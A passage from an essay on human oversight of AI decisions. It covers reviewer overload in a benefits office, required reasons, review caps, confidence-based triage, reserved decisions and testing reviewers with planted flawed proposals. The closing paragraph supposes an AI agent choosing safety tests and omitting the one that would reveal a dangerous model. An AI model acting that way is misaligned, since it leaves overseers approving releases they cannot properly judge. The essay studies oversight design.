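A less demanding idea is to make reviewers stop and think, for instance by asking for a reason before they can approve. At 30 seconds per file, this would still take three hours and 20 minutes for 400 files, nearly half of the officer's day. The prompt should also appear when she agrees with the software, because requiring a reason only for rejections would give her an incentive to approve. Somebody would also have to read a sample of her reasons, or she could paste the same sentence into every file.

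*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closest to testing this approach. In the first of three user studies, people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long display of an AI agent's steps. The researchers later tested a design that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. The time saved would help an overloaded reviewer, but the extra confidence is more worrying because it makes her less likely to ask for a second opinion when she is just as likely as before to be wrong. The study tested a way of presenting information and didn't require people to reflect, so it leaves open whether asking them for reasons would work better.

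The most direct answer to overload is to limit the number of files each officer reviews. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too many approval requests, or requests under time pressure, can make reviews worse and reduce the benefit of delegating. If each officer read at most 42 files a day, the agency would again need ten officers to read every file. It could keep one officer by sending her only the 42 files the software seemed most likely to have got wrong.

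This depends on how well the software can identify its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other. On 400 files, that would be a difference of 38 files, or more than six hours' reading. An agency that chose between the systems by their accuracy could unknowingly take on that much extra review every day.

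If the officer reviews only the cases the software flags as doubtful, she will never see the errors it makes with high confidence. She could instead read 32 flagged files and ten picked at random. She would find few errors in the random files, but over several months they would show how often the software was wrong when its confidence was high.

Sometimes there isn't enough time to review a decision properly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises people to set limits in advance and let the machine act within them, rather than put such decisions in an approval queue. This gives up individual review, but in the benefits office it would be more honest than asking an officer to approve 400 files at 63 seconds each.

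The remaining remedy is to reserve certain decisions for people, whatever the software can do. This takes relatively little staff time if the list is short, but everything that depends on a reserved decision may have to wait for it. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as AI does more of its research but, according to Pistillo and colleagues, has not yet said which ones. They suggest that such a list could include large training runs, the release of new models inside the company and any decision to shut agents down.

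Reserved decisions are also the hardest to test. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring how many of them people reject, but a company might make only four major release decisions a year. If it planted one flawed proposal a year, it would need 20 years to collect as many results as the benefits agency gets in 20 working days, and the few senior people involved would probably hear about the test. It could learn faster by altering the evidence from old decisions and giving the cases to managers who hadn't been involved, although these managers would know their answers had no real consequences.

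Even a good result would cover only the final approval. Suppose an AI agent decides which safety tests to run on a new model because nobody thought to reserve that choice for people. Executives who are excellent at spotting flaws in the proposals they receive could still release a dangerous model if the agent left out the test that would have revealed the danger.
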